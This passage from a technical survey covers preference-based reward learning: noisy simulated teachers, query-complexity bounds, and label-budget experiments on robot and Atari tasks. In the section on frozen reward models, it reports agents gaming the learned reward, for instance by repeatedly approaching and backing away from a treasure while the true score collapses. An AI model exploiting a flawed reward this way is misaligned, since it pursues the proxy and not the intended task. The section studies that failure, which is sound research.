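Mistake labels stop the growth but introduce another distortion. The teacher picks the better segment with probability 1 − ε on every pair, so fitting pushes every pair towards the same reward gap, ln((1 − ε)/ε). That gap is 2.2 at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at 0.2 and 0.8 at 0.3. Cao and colleagues pointed out that no reward can give three segments the same gap on every pair, so the fitted gaps are a compromise. For three segments compared equally often at ε = 0.1, neighbours end up 1.63 apart. The fitted reward then predicts that the teacher picks the better segment 84% of the time for neighbours and 96% for the outer pair, when the true frequency is 90% for both. These gaps are the same whether the segments are worth 40, 39 and 38 or 40, 39 and 0.

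The fit keeps the right order in that example because the learner compared every pair. If the learner compares only some pairs, the fit can get the order wrong even with unlimited labels. Suppose segments A, B, C and D are worth 13, 12, 11 and 10, and the learner compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D.

| Pair | True gap | Gap learned from Stoc (β = 1) | Gap learned from Mistake (ε = 0.1) |
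|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| A and B (never compared) | 1 | 1 | −2.2 |

With Mistake's labels, A is one standard gap above D and B is two above it, so the model wrongly ranks B over A. More labels on the same three pairs only make the model more certain of this order. If the learner also compares A with B as often as the other pairs, the gap between them becomes about 1.5 in the right direction. Oracle's labels on the original three pairs would not determine the order of A and B, but Stoc's labels do.

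The remaining teachers distort the fit in different ways. Equal labels close pairs as ties, which pulls their learned gaps to zero, and its clear choices widen the other gaps without limit. Myopic weights each step by its position in the segment, which is not an input to the reward model. The fit can therefore reproduce Myopic's choices only to the extent that the states indicate whether they come early or late.

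### Assuming the wrong teacher

In each of these cases, the learner's formula describes a different teacher from the one who gave the labels. The main studies of such mismatches mostly use demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and the learner infers the reward from their actions, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a nearly correct model of the person can, in the worst case, lead to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

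Hong and colleagues' construction makes the demonstrator slightly more likely to take actions in a tiny band around the ones in the data, and only when the true reward has particular parameters. The band is so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the probability density at the observed actions can be a billion times higher. The learner doesn't know this, so it infers a different reward to explain the actions. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. It doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a choice between two clips has only two outcomes, which leaves no room for such a band. Small errors in probability can still matter when a choice is nearly certain, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a preference of 99% means a reward gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% means a gap of 6.9.

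Hong and colleagues also proved that, under one condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average difference between the real person and the model. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of those parameters, for both the person and the model. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less likely, more of the same change must not make it more likely again.

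They tested this on grid mazes and on Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Simulated demonstrators planned too short-sightedly, misjudged the physics or had not finished learning the game. In every case, small errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player towards these people's behaviour.

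Among comparison teachers, Stoc meets the concavity condition but Mistake does not. The logarithm of Stoc's choice probability is concave in the reward gap. Mistake's probability jumps from ε to 1 − ε as the gap passes zero, so its logarithm is not concave. The reassuring theorem therefore doesn't cover Mistake, the most common noisy teacher in this field.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how reward inference is affected by a person's irrationality and by a learner's wrong model of that person. They simulated eight kinds of irrational planner, including short-sighted, over-optimistic and randomly erring ones, on 20 small random tasks with 64 possible rewards each. A learner that knew the planner's flaw inferred the reward by exact calculation. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of the flaw made this inference more accurate than it was with a perfectly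 rational planner.

In a driving simulation, a short-sighted driver revealed more about the reward than a far-sighted one. The far-sighted driver, who planned seven steps ahead, merged between two cars under all four possible rewards, so watching this driver revealed almost nothing about which reward was true. The short-sighted driver, who planned three steps ahead, overtook by leaving the road when the reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. The log loss, which is lower when the learner gives the true reward more probability, was 1.38 for the far-sighted driver and 0.69 for the short-sighted one. Giving all four rewards equal probability would score 1.39.

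The benefit disappeared when Chan and colleagues had the learner wrongly assume that every planner was rational apart from random errors, the demonstration counterpart of Stoc. The resulting harm was much larger than any difference between flaws, and in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. A learner that assumed the right kind of flaw but the wrong degree often did much better. This suggests that a learner using comparisons from the Myopic teacher might gain from discounting early steps even if it gets the discount wrong, though Chan and colleagues did not test this.

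A learner can be wrong about which options the person had, but this mismatch is less of a concern with comparisons, because the learner knows that the options were the two clips. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied the problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In one of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at a goal, while the learner assumed that the person had also seen and rejected a path that avoided lava altogether. The learner inferred a badly wrong reward. Averaged over many random cases, some mistakes of this kind did no harm, while others led the learner to believe the opposite of the truth.

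### How many queries are enough

Several groups have proved limits on the number of queries a learner needs. Wang and colleagues did so by placing a program between the teacher and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The program keeps every reward function that fits the teacher's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in an episode), the program checks whether these functions all give it nearly the same reward. If they do, the program returns that reward. If not, the teacher compares the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory many times, and the program converts the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins into a reward gap between the two.

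The agent needs no more experience than it would with a visible reward. The number of queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and $d$ measures how complex the reward function can be. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is roughly the number of features. The term $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into choice probabilities. The proof assumes that the learner knows this curve and that the true reward belongs to a known family of functions.

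This formula also covers random flips. If a Stoc teacher also reverses its choices with a known probability ε, the slope of its curve is multiplied by 1 − 2ε everywhere. The bound then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same as for a simple average.

Sharper teachers also make the bound worse. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the gap grows, and at a gap of 10 with β = 1 its slope is 0.000045. For an oracle the slope is zero everywhere except at a tie, and the bound becomes infinite. The slope at the widest gap is largest for a teacher who picks the better of the two most unequal trajectories about 82% of the time. Some noise helps here because the program has to measure the sizes of gaps, and an almost certain choice reveals little about size.

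The bound is also far above the budgets that researchers use. For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and a policy within a tenth of the maximum return, the formula gives 16 million queries before division by $\alpha^2$. The bound covers the worst possible task of that size, so it doesn't predict how many queries a typical one needs. The method also requires independent answers to the same question, which rules out Myopic. Wang and colleagues similarly note that people would be unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently.

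Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, proved bounds for a simpler problem, the hidden-utility bandit. At each step, a learner either takes an item at random from one of several sources, without seeing its value, or pays a teacher to compare two items. The upper bound on the number of queries is

$$\frac{r\,(1-p)}{p\,\kappa}$$

where $p$ is the teacher's accuracy on the hardest comparison and $r$ is the number of right answers the learner needs. The paper calls $\kappa$ the confidence, but the formula makes sense only if $\kappa$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $r$ = 100 and $\kappa$ = 0.05, the bound is 222 at 90% accuracy and 1,333 at 60%. For a perfect teacher it is zero, so it appears to count only the wrong answers, and $r$ has to be added.

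This bound is a poor guide to how many more labels a noisy teacher requires. At 50% accuracy it gives 2,000, although no number of random labels is enough to learn a reward. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that $p$ must exceed 0.5 for the bound to be informative. The number of right answers needed must also rise as accuracy falls, and they suggest estimating it from experiments. Their lower bound grows with the number of possible pairs because it requires a right answer for each one. One hundred segments form 4,950 pairs, but a learner that infers some comparisons from others could rank the segments with far fewer labels.

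*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence with two numbers, the usual β and a second number, λ, that measures how closely the rater's own idea of the reward matches the true one. A low λ produces errors that persist from one comparison to the next. Among the standard B-Pref teachers, only Myopic makes such errors. The learner starts with $N$ comparisons from this rater and collects more while it acts. The task has finitely many states, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

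Their bound on the lost return shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, but more slowly for a less competent rater. If a rater knows the true reward but their error rate on the closest pair rises from 12% to 38%, $N$ has to grow by a factor of about 10.6 to keep the relevant term of the bound equally small. The averaging factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² grows by a factor of 9.7 over the same range, so two quite different arguments give nearly the same estimate of how much more data noise requires. In experiments on two small benchmark tasks, the learner also lost less return as β, λ and $N$ rose.

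A sharper rater improves this bound and worsens the one from Wang and colleagues, because the proof by Agnihotri and colleagues uses how often each action appears in winning and losing trajectories, not the size of the reward gaps. Counting wins can mislead when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action turns out slightly better than the alternative 60% of the time and much worse 40% of the time. A sharp rater prefers it in 60% of comparisons, although its average reward is lower. The claim that the loss vanishes as the rater becomes an expert is therefore hard to reconcile with the gamble described by Wang and colleagues, where even a perfect teacher's labels don't determine the best action.

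### When to ask the less reliable teacher

If errors can reveal the sizes of gaps, a learner with several teachers should sometimes choose one who makes more errors. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) works out when it should. The teachers all follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same true reward but different values of β, which the learner knows. For each query, the learner calculates which teacher's answer is expected to improve its estimate most, and asks that teacher.

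A learner that doesn't yet know which item is better should ask the sharpest teacher. Once it is fairly sure of the order, that teacher's answer is predictable and adds little, while a noisier teacher's occasional errors help to show how large the gap is. For a gap of known approximate size, the information that one answer gives about the exact size is proportional to

$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a right answer. This is largest when β times the gap is 2.4, which means a teacher who is right 92% of the time. For a gap of 2, the ideal β is 1.2, and a teacher with β = 4 supplies about a twentieth as much information per answer.

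Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender with three features, 21 teachers with β from 0 to 4, and 100 random queries. Choosing the teacher by expected improvement gave more accurate rewards than always asking the least noisy teacher, always asking one with β = 1, or choosing at random. On average, the learner started with low-noise teachers and moved to noisier ones as it became more certain.

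Freedman and colleagues added costs to the problem and let the learner plan several steps ahead. In their main experiment, a program recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. A learner that chose which professor to consult earned more and estimated the values more accurately than one assigned a professor at random. But this is weak evidence that noisy teachers help. A professor with β = 0.01 picks the better of two options only 52.5% of the time even when their values differ by 10, so two of the three professors were practically guessing. Most of the gain probably came from avoiding them. The simpler methods were at a further disadvantage because they always consulted the professor with β = 0.01.

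None of this makes the Mistake teacher more useful, because its errors don't depend on the size of the reward gap between the options. A learner that treats these random flips as evidence that the options are close will underestimate large gaps. The learner also has to know β, which it cannot separate from the scale of the reward using one teacher's answers. Freedman and colleagues show that several teachers' β values can be compared by having all of them answer the same question repeatedly, which gives the ratios between the values but not their absolute size.

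### What the proofs leave out

PEBBLE and its successors differ from the learners in these proofs in three ways that affect how much a wrong label harms learning. The first is the neural reward model. The proofs mostly assume a small set of possible rewards, a table of states or a weighted sum of known features, so many other labels contradict a wrong one. A neural network usually has far more weights than there are labels. Given enough training, it can fit every label, including the flipped ones, and the errors then stay in the learned reward instead of averaging out. How much a network averages out errors and how much it memorises them depends on its design and on when training stops.

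These papers also differ from PEBBLE in how they select queries. Barnett and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues draw their pairs at random. Wang and colleagues' program chooses when to query, but it repeats each query many times and always uses the same reference. PEBBLE normally queries each pair once and favours pairs whose outcome is hard for the model to predict. A flipped label can make a settled comparison look uncertain again, leading PEBBLE to query similar pairs. Those queries may correct the error or use up labels needed elsewhere.

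The policy also changes during training, and the clips change with it. A wrong label in the first session can steer the agent towards poor behaviour, which then fills the later queries. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² does not depend on when errors occur, even though a wrong label in the last session affects no queries.

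## Experiments that vary the number of labels from a perfect teacher

A learner needs many labels even from an oracle, which makes no errors to average out, because each label shows only which of two short clips is better. Since 2017, researchers have trained agents with different numbers of oracle labels and compared the agents' scores. These scores also depend on which clips the oracle compares and how well the learner uses the labels.

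### Simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs per budget. With 700 labels, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on every task. With 1,400, they slightly outperformed the agents trained on the true reward, although training on a learned reward was less stable and gave more variable results.

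Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward gives credit earlier than the true one. For example, a robot might crouch before it leaps. The true reward function rewards only the forward movement, but a label covers the whole clip. Crouching often appears in the preferred clips, so the reward model gives it some credit too.

The true rewards in these tasks were simple functions of distances, positions and speeds, which probably made them easy to learn from a few hundred labels. The number of labels needed also depends on the learning method. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues tested 400, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE reached the same return as its underlying algorithm did with the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method did not match the return of its own underlying algorithm with the true reward, even with 2,100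 labels.

### Atari games

Video games were harder. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 3,300 oracle labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents trained with labels improved a lot but did not reach that level.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, varied the budget more systematically on nine games. Their full schedule used 6,800 labels: 500 before the main training and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps at a falling rate. For three smaller schedules, they divided every batch by 2, 4 or 6, for totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. They ran each schedule three times, with and without recordings of an expert playing the game. They replaced the on-policy algorithm used in 2017 with DQN, which learns from stored experience.

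The scores below come from agents that learned from oracle labels alone, without recordings of expert play.

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
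| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

More labels often made little difference, and sometimes the score fell. With three runs per entry, some of these changes may be due to chance, and the Breakout score depends heavily on whether the agent learns to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. The choice of algorithm often mattered more than the number of labels. On Enduro, a driving game, the 2017 agent scored 0 with 5,500 labels, while DQN scored 1,400 with 3,400.

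On the other three games, extra labels did not help agents without demonstrations. These agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye at any budget, and they did not improve on Hero as the budget grew. In all three games, an agent has to explore a long way to score. Many clip pairs from Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye therefore contain no reward in either clip, and the oracle can only label them as ties.

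Demonstrations gave the agent a better start, because it first learned to imitate the expert and its clips then contained more behaviour worth comparing. With this start, performance on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert improved as the label budget grew. On Q\*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations produced a better agent than 6,800 without. Counting both labelling and recording time, Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

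On Private Eye, adding labels to demonstrations made the agent worse than imitation alone. The fix was to pair clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's play and automatically mark the expert's as better. On Enduro, the demonstrations were the problem because the expert played rather poorly, and extra labels raised the score only when the agent did not use the demonstrations.

A larger label budget would not easily fix the agent's failure in Seaquest. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent did not learn this in any set-up. Its best-equipped version scored 500 with 6,800 labels, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 12,400. Ibarz and colleagues gave two reasons. They had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a penalty too small to outweigh the benefit of extra time to shoot enemies. The labels also failed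 to convey how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for shooting.

### How closely the learned reward followed the true one

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether low scores came from the reward model or from the agent's training. They took agents and reward models from successful runs with 6,800 labels, stopped training both, and plotted the learned reward against the true reward, summed over stretches of 25 and of 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and a constant, the points lie on a straight line.

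In most games the plotted points were reasonably close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps. In Enduro, the learned reward was useful but inexact. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so the oracle often ranks two nearly identical clips by a one-point difference. The reward model didn't learn these tiny differences, and its loss stayed more than four times the lowest possible value. But it did learn to give crashes low reward, which was enough for the agent to drive well.

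The match was worse over 25 steps, partly because a label shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10. To learn that the first gap is larger, the model has to see comparisons with clips whose value lies in between. In games that rarely award points, many comparisons are also ties, which leaves fewer informative labels.

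B-Pref (Lee et al.) likewise found that PEBBLE's learned rewards rose and fell with the true reward on both movement and robot-arm tasks. But the plots showing this, like those for Atari, used behaviour from the agent trained alongside the reward model. The labels covered similar behaviour, so the reward model should be most accurate on it.

### Agents that exploited a frozen reward

For each game, Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from their best run with the full budget and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though its reward was good from the first step.

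In these three games, the learned reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. Ibarz and colleagues linked this to the poor match between learned and true reward over short stretches. Suppose the model gives reward as the agent approaches a treasure, a few steps before the game does. The totals still agree over 1,000 steps of normal play, but an agent can collect the learned reward repeatedly by approaching and backing away.

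When labelling continues during training, the agent doesn't exploit errors in the reward model for long. Once the exploiting behaviour becomes common, it appears in the clips, the oracle ranks it low, and the new labels correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during normal training, but saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Labels are therefore useful partly because they correct errors that the agent is exploiting at the time.

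This also affects experiments with a fixed budget, because the reward model is frozen after the last label. The agent then continues from its existing policy instead of starting again, so the risk is probably lower than in the Atari test. But if the agent discovers a mistake in the reward model, no later label can correct it.

### Which pairs to ask about, and when

B-Pref compared several ways of choosing pairs for PEBBLE on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs each. Besides random choice, it tested the two uncertainty methods described earlier: disagreement between reward models, and entropy (PEBBLE's default), which favours hard-to-predict pairs. It also tested coverage, which ignores the model's predictions and keeps pairs whose states differ from one another, so that the queries span a wide range of behaviour, and combinations of coverage with each uncertainty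 method. Disagreement and entropy gave the best agents. Coverage was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. With the Equal teacher, the two uncertainty methods produced higher returns even though they led to more ties, so a tie on an uncertain pair was apparently more useful than a clear answer on an easy one.

This advantage did not extend to Walker or Cheetah. Ibarz and colleagues had already stopped using disagreement to choose queries on Atari, because it was no better than random choice and slowed training.

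The length of the clips also affects how much a reward model learns from a fixed number of labels. Christiano and colleagues found that a label on a longer clip gave the reward model more information overall, but less per frame. They would have needed many more labels to get the same results from single frames. People took a while just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time began to grow in proportion to the clip.

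The timing of the labels mattered less than which queries were labeled. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of oracle labels. The first used the same number of queries in every session. The second started with twice as many and then decreased, with a batch size roughly proportional to $T/(T+t)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the length of an episode. The third started with half as many and then increased. Neither changing schedule gave a large gain over the constant one on most tasks. The exact schedule seems to matter little as long as labels keep arriving during training.

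### Queries that help the current policy

Labelling uncertain pairs may help less than expected because they often show behaviour the agent has abandoned. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrated this with a task in which a point has to move across a flat square to a goal. PEBBLE got only eight labels, each on clips of five steps. Random selection and selection by disagreement both mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The labels improved the reward there but did not help the agent with its next move.

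To fix this, they draw the queries at random from the agent's most recent behaviour, usually its last ten episodes. The full method, which they call QPA (query-policy alignment), also takes half of the policy's training experience from these recent episodes and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound on how far the agent's estimate of future reward can be from the truth:

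$$\text{error in estimated future reward} \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here $e$ is the average error of the learned reward on the states and actions of the current policy, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and $\alpha$ is the error that the learning algorithm adds. With the discount of 0.99 that Hu and colleagues use, an average reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the estimate by up to 1. Reward errors on states and actions that the policy never visits don't affect the bound. But the bound concerns how well the agent judges its current policy, and to improve, the agent also has to judge actions that it rarely takes. QPA relies on soft actor-critic's built-in random exploration for this, and Hu and colleagues found this exploration important to QPA's performance.

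Experiments support choosing recent clips. Adding only this selection method to PEBBLE raised scores considerably on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of QPA's queries were drawn from all stored behaviour instead. However, very recent clips can be so similar that comparing them yields little information.

When QPA received more labels, spread over all of training, it often learned faster than an agent with the true reward, and it also scored higher on Quadruped-run. This agrees with the 2017 explanation that a learned reward can guide an agent better than the true one. When the labels stopped earlier, QPA's progress stalled on some tasks. All these scores come from agents that trained alongside their reward model. A reward that is accurate mainly around recent behaviour may work poorly for a new agent, which is the problem McKinney and colleagues found.

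### Getting more out of each label

Three methods from 2022 build on PEBBLE and try to save labels in other ways.

For every labelled pair, SURF draws four unlabelled pairs. If the reward model gives one clip in an unlabelled pair at least a 99% chance of being preferred, SURF uses that prediction as a label. It also randomly trims labelled clips from 60 steps to between 45 and 55, so that the model trains on several versions of the same comparison.

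RUNE changes how the agent explores by adding a reward bonus for states on which several reward models disagree. The bonus leads the agent to try behaviour whose reward is still uncertain from the labels collected so far.

Meta-Reward-Net changes how the reward model learns. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a Q-function, an estimate of how much future reward an action will bring. Meta-Reward-Net first updates the Q-function with the current learned reward, then adjusts the reward so that the updated Q-function matches the teacher's labels more closely.

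Hu and colleagues compared PEBBLE, SURF and QPA at several budgets of oracle labels. The table gives the average return over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
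| Cheetah-run | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Quadruped-run | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |

On Walker, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE with 150, so a better method can help more than doubling the budget. The effect of extra labels also differs between tasks. On Cheetah, QPA gained nothing between 100 and 140 labels. On Humanoid-stand, where a two-legged figure with 21 controls must stay upright, doubling the budget raised PEBBLE from 6% to 77% of the true-reward score. A method's results at one budget can therefore be a poor guide to its results at another. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often above 100 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

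SURF's benefit was less consistent than QPA's. It helped most on Walker, but it succeeded less often than plain PEBBLE on three robot-arm tasks with 2,000 or 3,000 labels. Hu and colleagues found that QPA beat Meta-Reward-Net on most of the movement tasks they tried.

### Overfitting to a small number of right labels

A reward model can also overfit correct labels. A larger gap between the two predicted rewards always fits an oracle's label better, so the gaps keep growing during training. With few labels, the model becomes extremely confident about the pairs it has seen and unreliable on others. Ibarz and colleagues had already tried to limit overfitting by adding noise to the images, randomly disabling parts of the network and penalising large rewards.

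B-Pref hints that the oracle makes the problem worse by always picking a winner. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues trained better agents with the Equal and Skip teachers than with the oracle. The Equal teacher labels close pairs as ties, which makes the model less likely to exaggerate trivial differences.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addressed overfitting by softening the labels. It trains the model to predict that the winner wins with a probability slightly below 1, such as 0.9. The best gap between the two totals is then finite. It is 2.2 for a target of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99, the same as with a Mistake teacher whose error rate is 0.1 or 0.01. STAR therefore fits an oracle's labels as if a small share of them were wrong, without the damage of actual flips. In B-Pref, similar softening had given only marginal gains with labels from the Mistake teacher.

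STAR also changes how the policy is trained. An agent prefers actions with a high estimated value, and these are often the ones it has overestimated. Bai and colleagues therefore train a second, more conservative Q-function only on actions that the agent has taken, and penalise the policy for moving far from actions that score highly under this function. On Cheetah, SURF overestimated future reward by 32%, Meta-Reward-Net by 25% and STAR by 7%.

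The STAR experiments used 100 labels from a perfect teacher on Cheetah-run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 on Walker-walk, 1,000 on Quadruped-walk and 4,000 on Sweep Into. B-Pref's smallest budget for Button Press was 10,000 labels. Averaged over the six tasks, STAR reached 94% of the score obtained with the true reward, compared with 70% for Meta-Reward-Net, 53% for PEBBLE and 43% for SURF. On the robot-arm tasks alone, STAR averaged 100% of the true-reward score, though the arm may still have failed on some attempts.

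The researchers also removed the two changes separately. Cheetah scores are returns, and the others are success rates.

| | Cheetah-run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 492 | 10% | 42% |
| Softened labels only | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Policy penalty only | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 714 | 65% | 81% |

Softened labels helped on all three tasks, and on Cheetah and Window Open they also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. But the policy penalty helped more, even though it doesn't change how the reward model fits a label. STAR thus needs fewer labels in large part because its agent makes better use of an imperfect reward.

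Even softening the target to 0.99 noticeably improved performance. Stronger softening worked best on tasks with 100 labels and weaker softening on those with 1,000 or more, which suggests that overfitting becomes less severe with more labels. On Walker, Bai and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 1,000 labels. All methods improved with more labels, and STAR performed best at every budget. The comparison did not include QPA, so it does not show whether STAR or QPA needs fewer labels.

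## Experiments that vary the teacher's errors and the number of labels

An oracle's labels are all correct, so experiments with an oracle measure only how much having few labels limits learning. In other experiments the teacher makes mistakes, and a few studies vary the error rate and the number of labels together. Their results allow a test of the theoretical estimate that, when a teacher flips a share ε of its answers at random, each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² as much as a label from an oracle.

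### Six teachers on the same tasks

For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues trained two learners, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, with each of the six standard teachers on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into, running every combination ten times. PrefPPO was their update of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm. Both learners had the same exploration phase and chose queries by disagreement, and neither had information about the kind of teacher. The score was the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of a single failed run.

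PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On Quadruped, however, the Equal and Skip teachers led to better results than the oracle. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by the widest margin on the robot arm.

It is less obvious why Stoc does so much harm, since most of its errors fall on pairs of nearly equal value. One possible explanation is that its errors are most frequent at the start of training, when the learner has few other labels to correct them. When a Walker agent's average return is 100, a typical 50-step clip earns about 5, and two such clips may easily differ by only 1. At that gap, Stoc picks the worse clip 27% of the time.

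Lee and colleagues published these scores as charts. Cheng and colleagues later published numbers for four of the teachers, with five runs each. They compared PEBBLE, Meta-Reward-Net and their own method, RIME, which filters and flips suspicious labels. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return for Walker and Quadruped, and of the success rate in percent for Hammer, where a robot arm must hammer a screw into a wall.

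| Task | Learner | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
| Walker | Meta-Reward-Net | 914 ± 52 | 943 ± 14 | 920 ± 49 | 882 ± 20 |
| Walker | RIME | 959 ± 3 | 955 ± 1 | 951 ± 16 | 952 ± 2 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
| Quadruped | Meta-Reward-Net | 683 ± 182 | 667 ± 298 | 653 ± 151 | 526 ± 234 |
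| Quadruped | RIME | 678 ± 33 | 784 ± 57 | 756 ± 116 | 688 ± 131 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 | 48 ± 40 |
| Hammer | Meta-Reward-Net | 67 ± 40 | 44 ± 35 | 52 ± 23 | 42 ± 34 |
| Hammer | RIME | 56 ± 27 | 54 ± 36 | 55 ± 34 | 71 ± 39 |

On Button Press, every learner succeeded at least 99.6% of the time with all four teachers.

On Quadruped, PEBBLE again did better with Equal and Skip than with the oracle, and so did RIME, but Meta-Reward-Net did not. The results vary enough between runs to make any single comparison doubtful. With five runs, a standard deviation of 194 gives a standard error of about 87 points, so PEBBLE's gain of 156 points from Skip could be partly luck. The stronger evidence for Equal and Skip is that two separate studies found the same thing. On Hammer, the standard deviations are about as large as the averages, which makes it impossible to rank the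 teachers.

The Myopic teacher lowered PEBBLE's average score on Walker by 114 points and made its scores vary much more between runs, but it did not change PEBBLE's average on Quadruped. One would expect the effect to differ between tasks, because this teacher errs only when the reward changes within a clip, and some gaits produce many more such clips than others.

### Raising the error rate

Cheng and colleagues also trained PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher at three error rates, with the number of labels fixed. The table shows those results beside the oracle scores from above. The paper lists no separate budget for the oracle runs, but it sets budgets by error rate and uses a single budget for all rates below 0.2. The oracle's error rate is zero, so its column should be comparable with the others.

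| Task | Labels | Oracle | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 749 ± 123 | 490 ± 252 | 230 ± 172 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 292 ± 166 | 171 ± 26 | 125 ± 38 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 100% | 93% ± 11 | 22% ± 15 | 18% ± 25 |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% ± 41 | 20% ± 18 | 16% ± 12 |

An agent can earn some of this return without learning the task. Under the reward formulas in Cao and colleagues' paper, a walker that stands upright and never moves earns a sixth of the maximum, or 167 points per episode. PEBBLE's walkers averaged only slightly more than that when 30% of the labels were wrong. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest a similar baseline. When they trained RIME with a 50% error rate, at which labels contain no information, its walkers still scored 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000.

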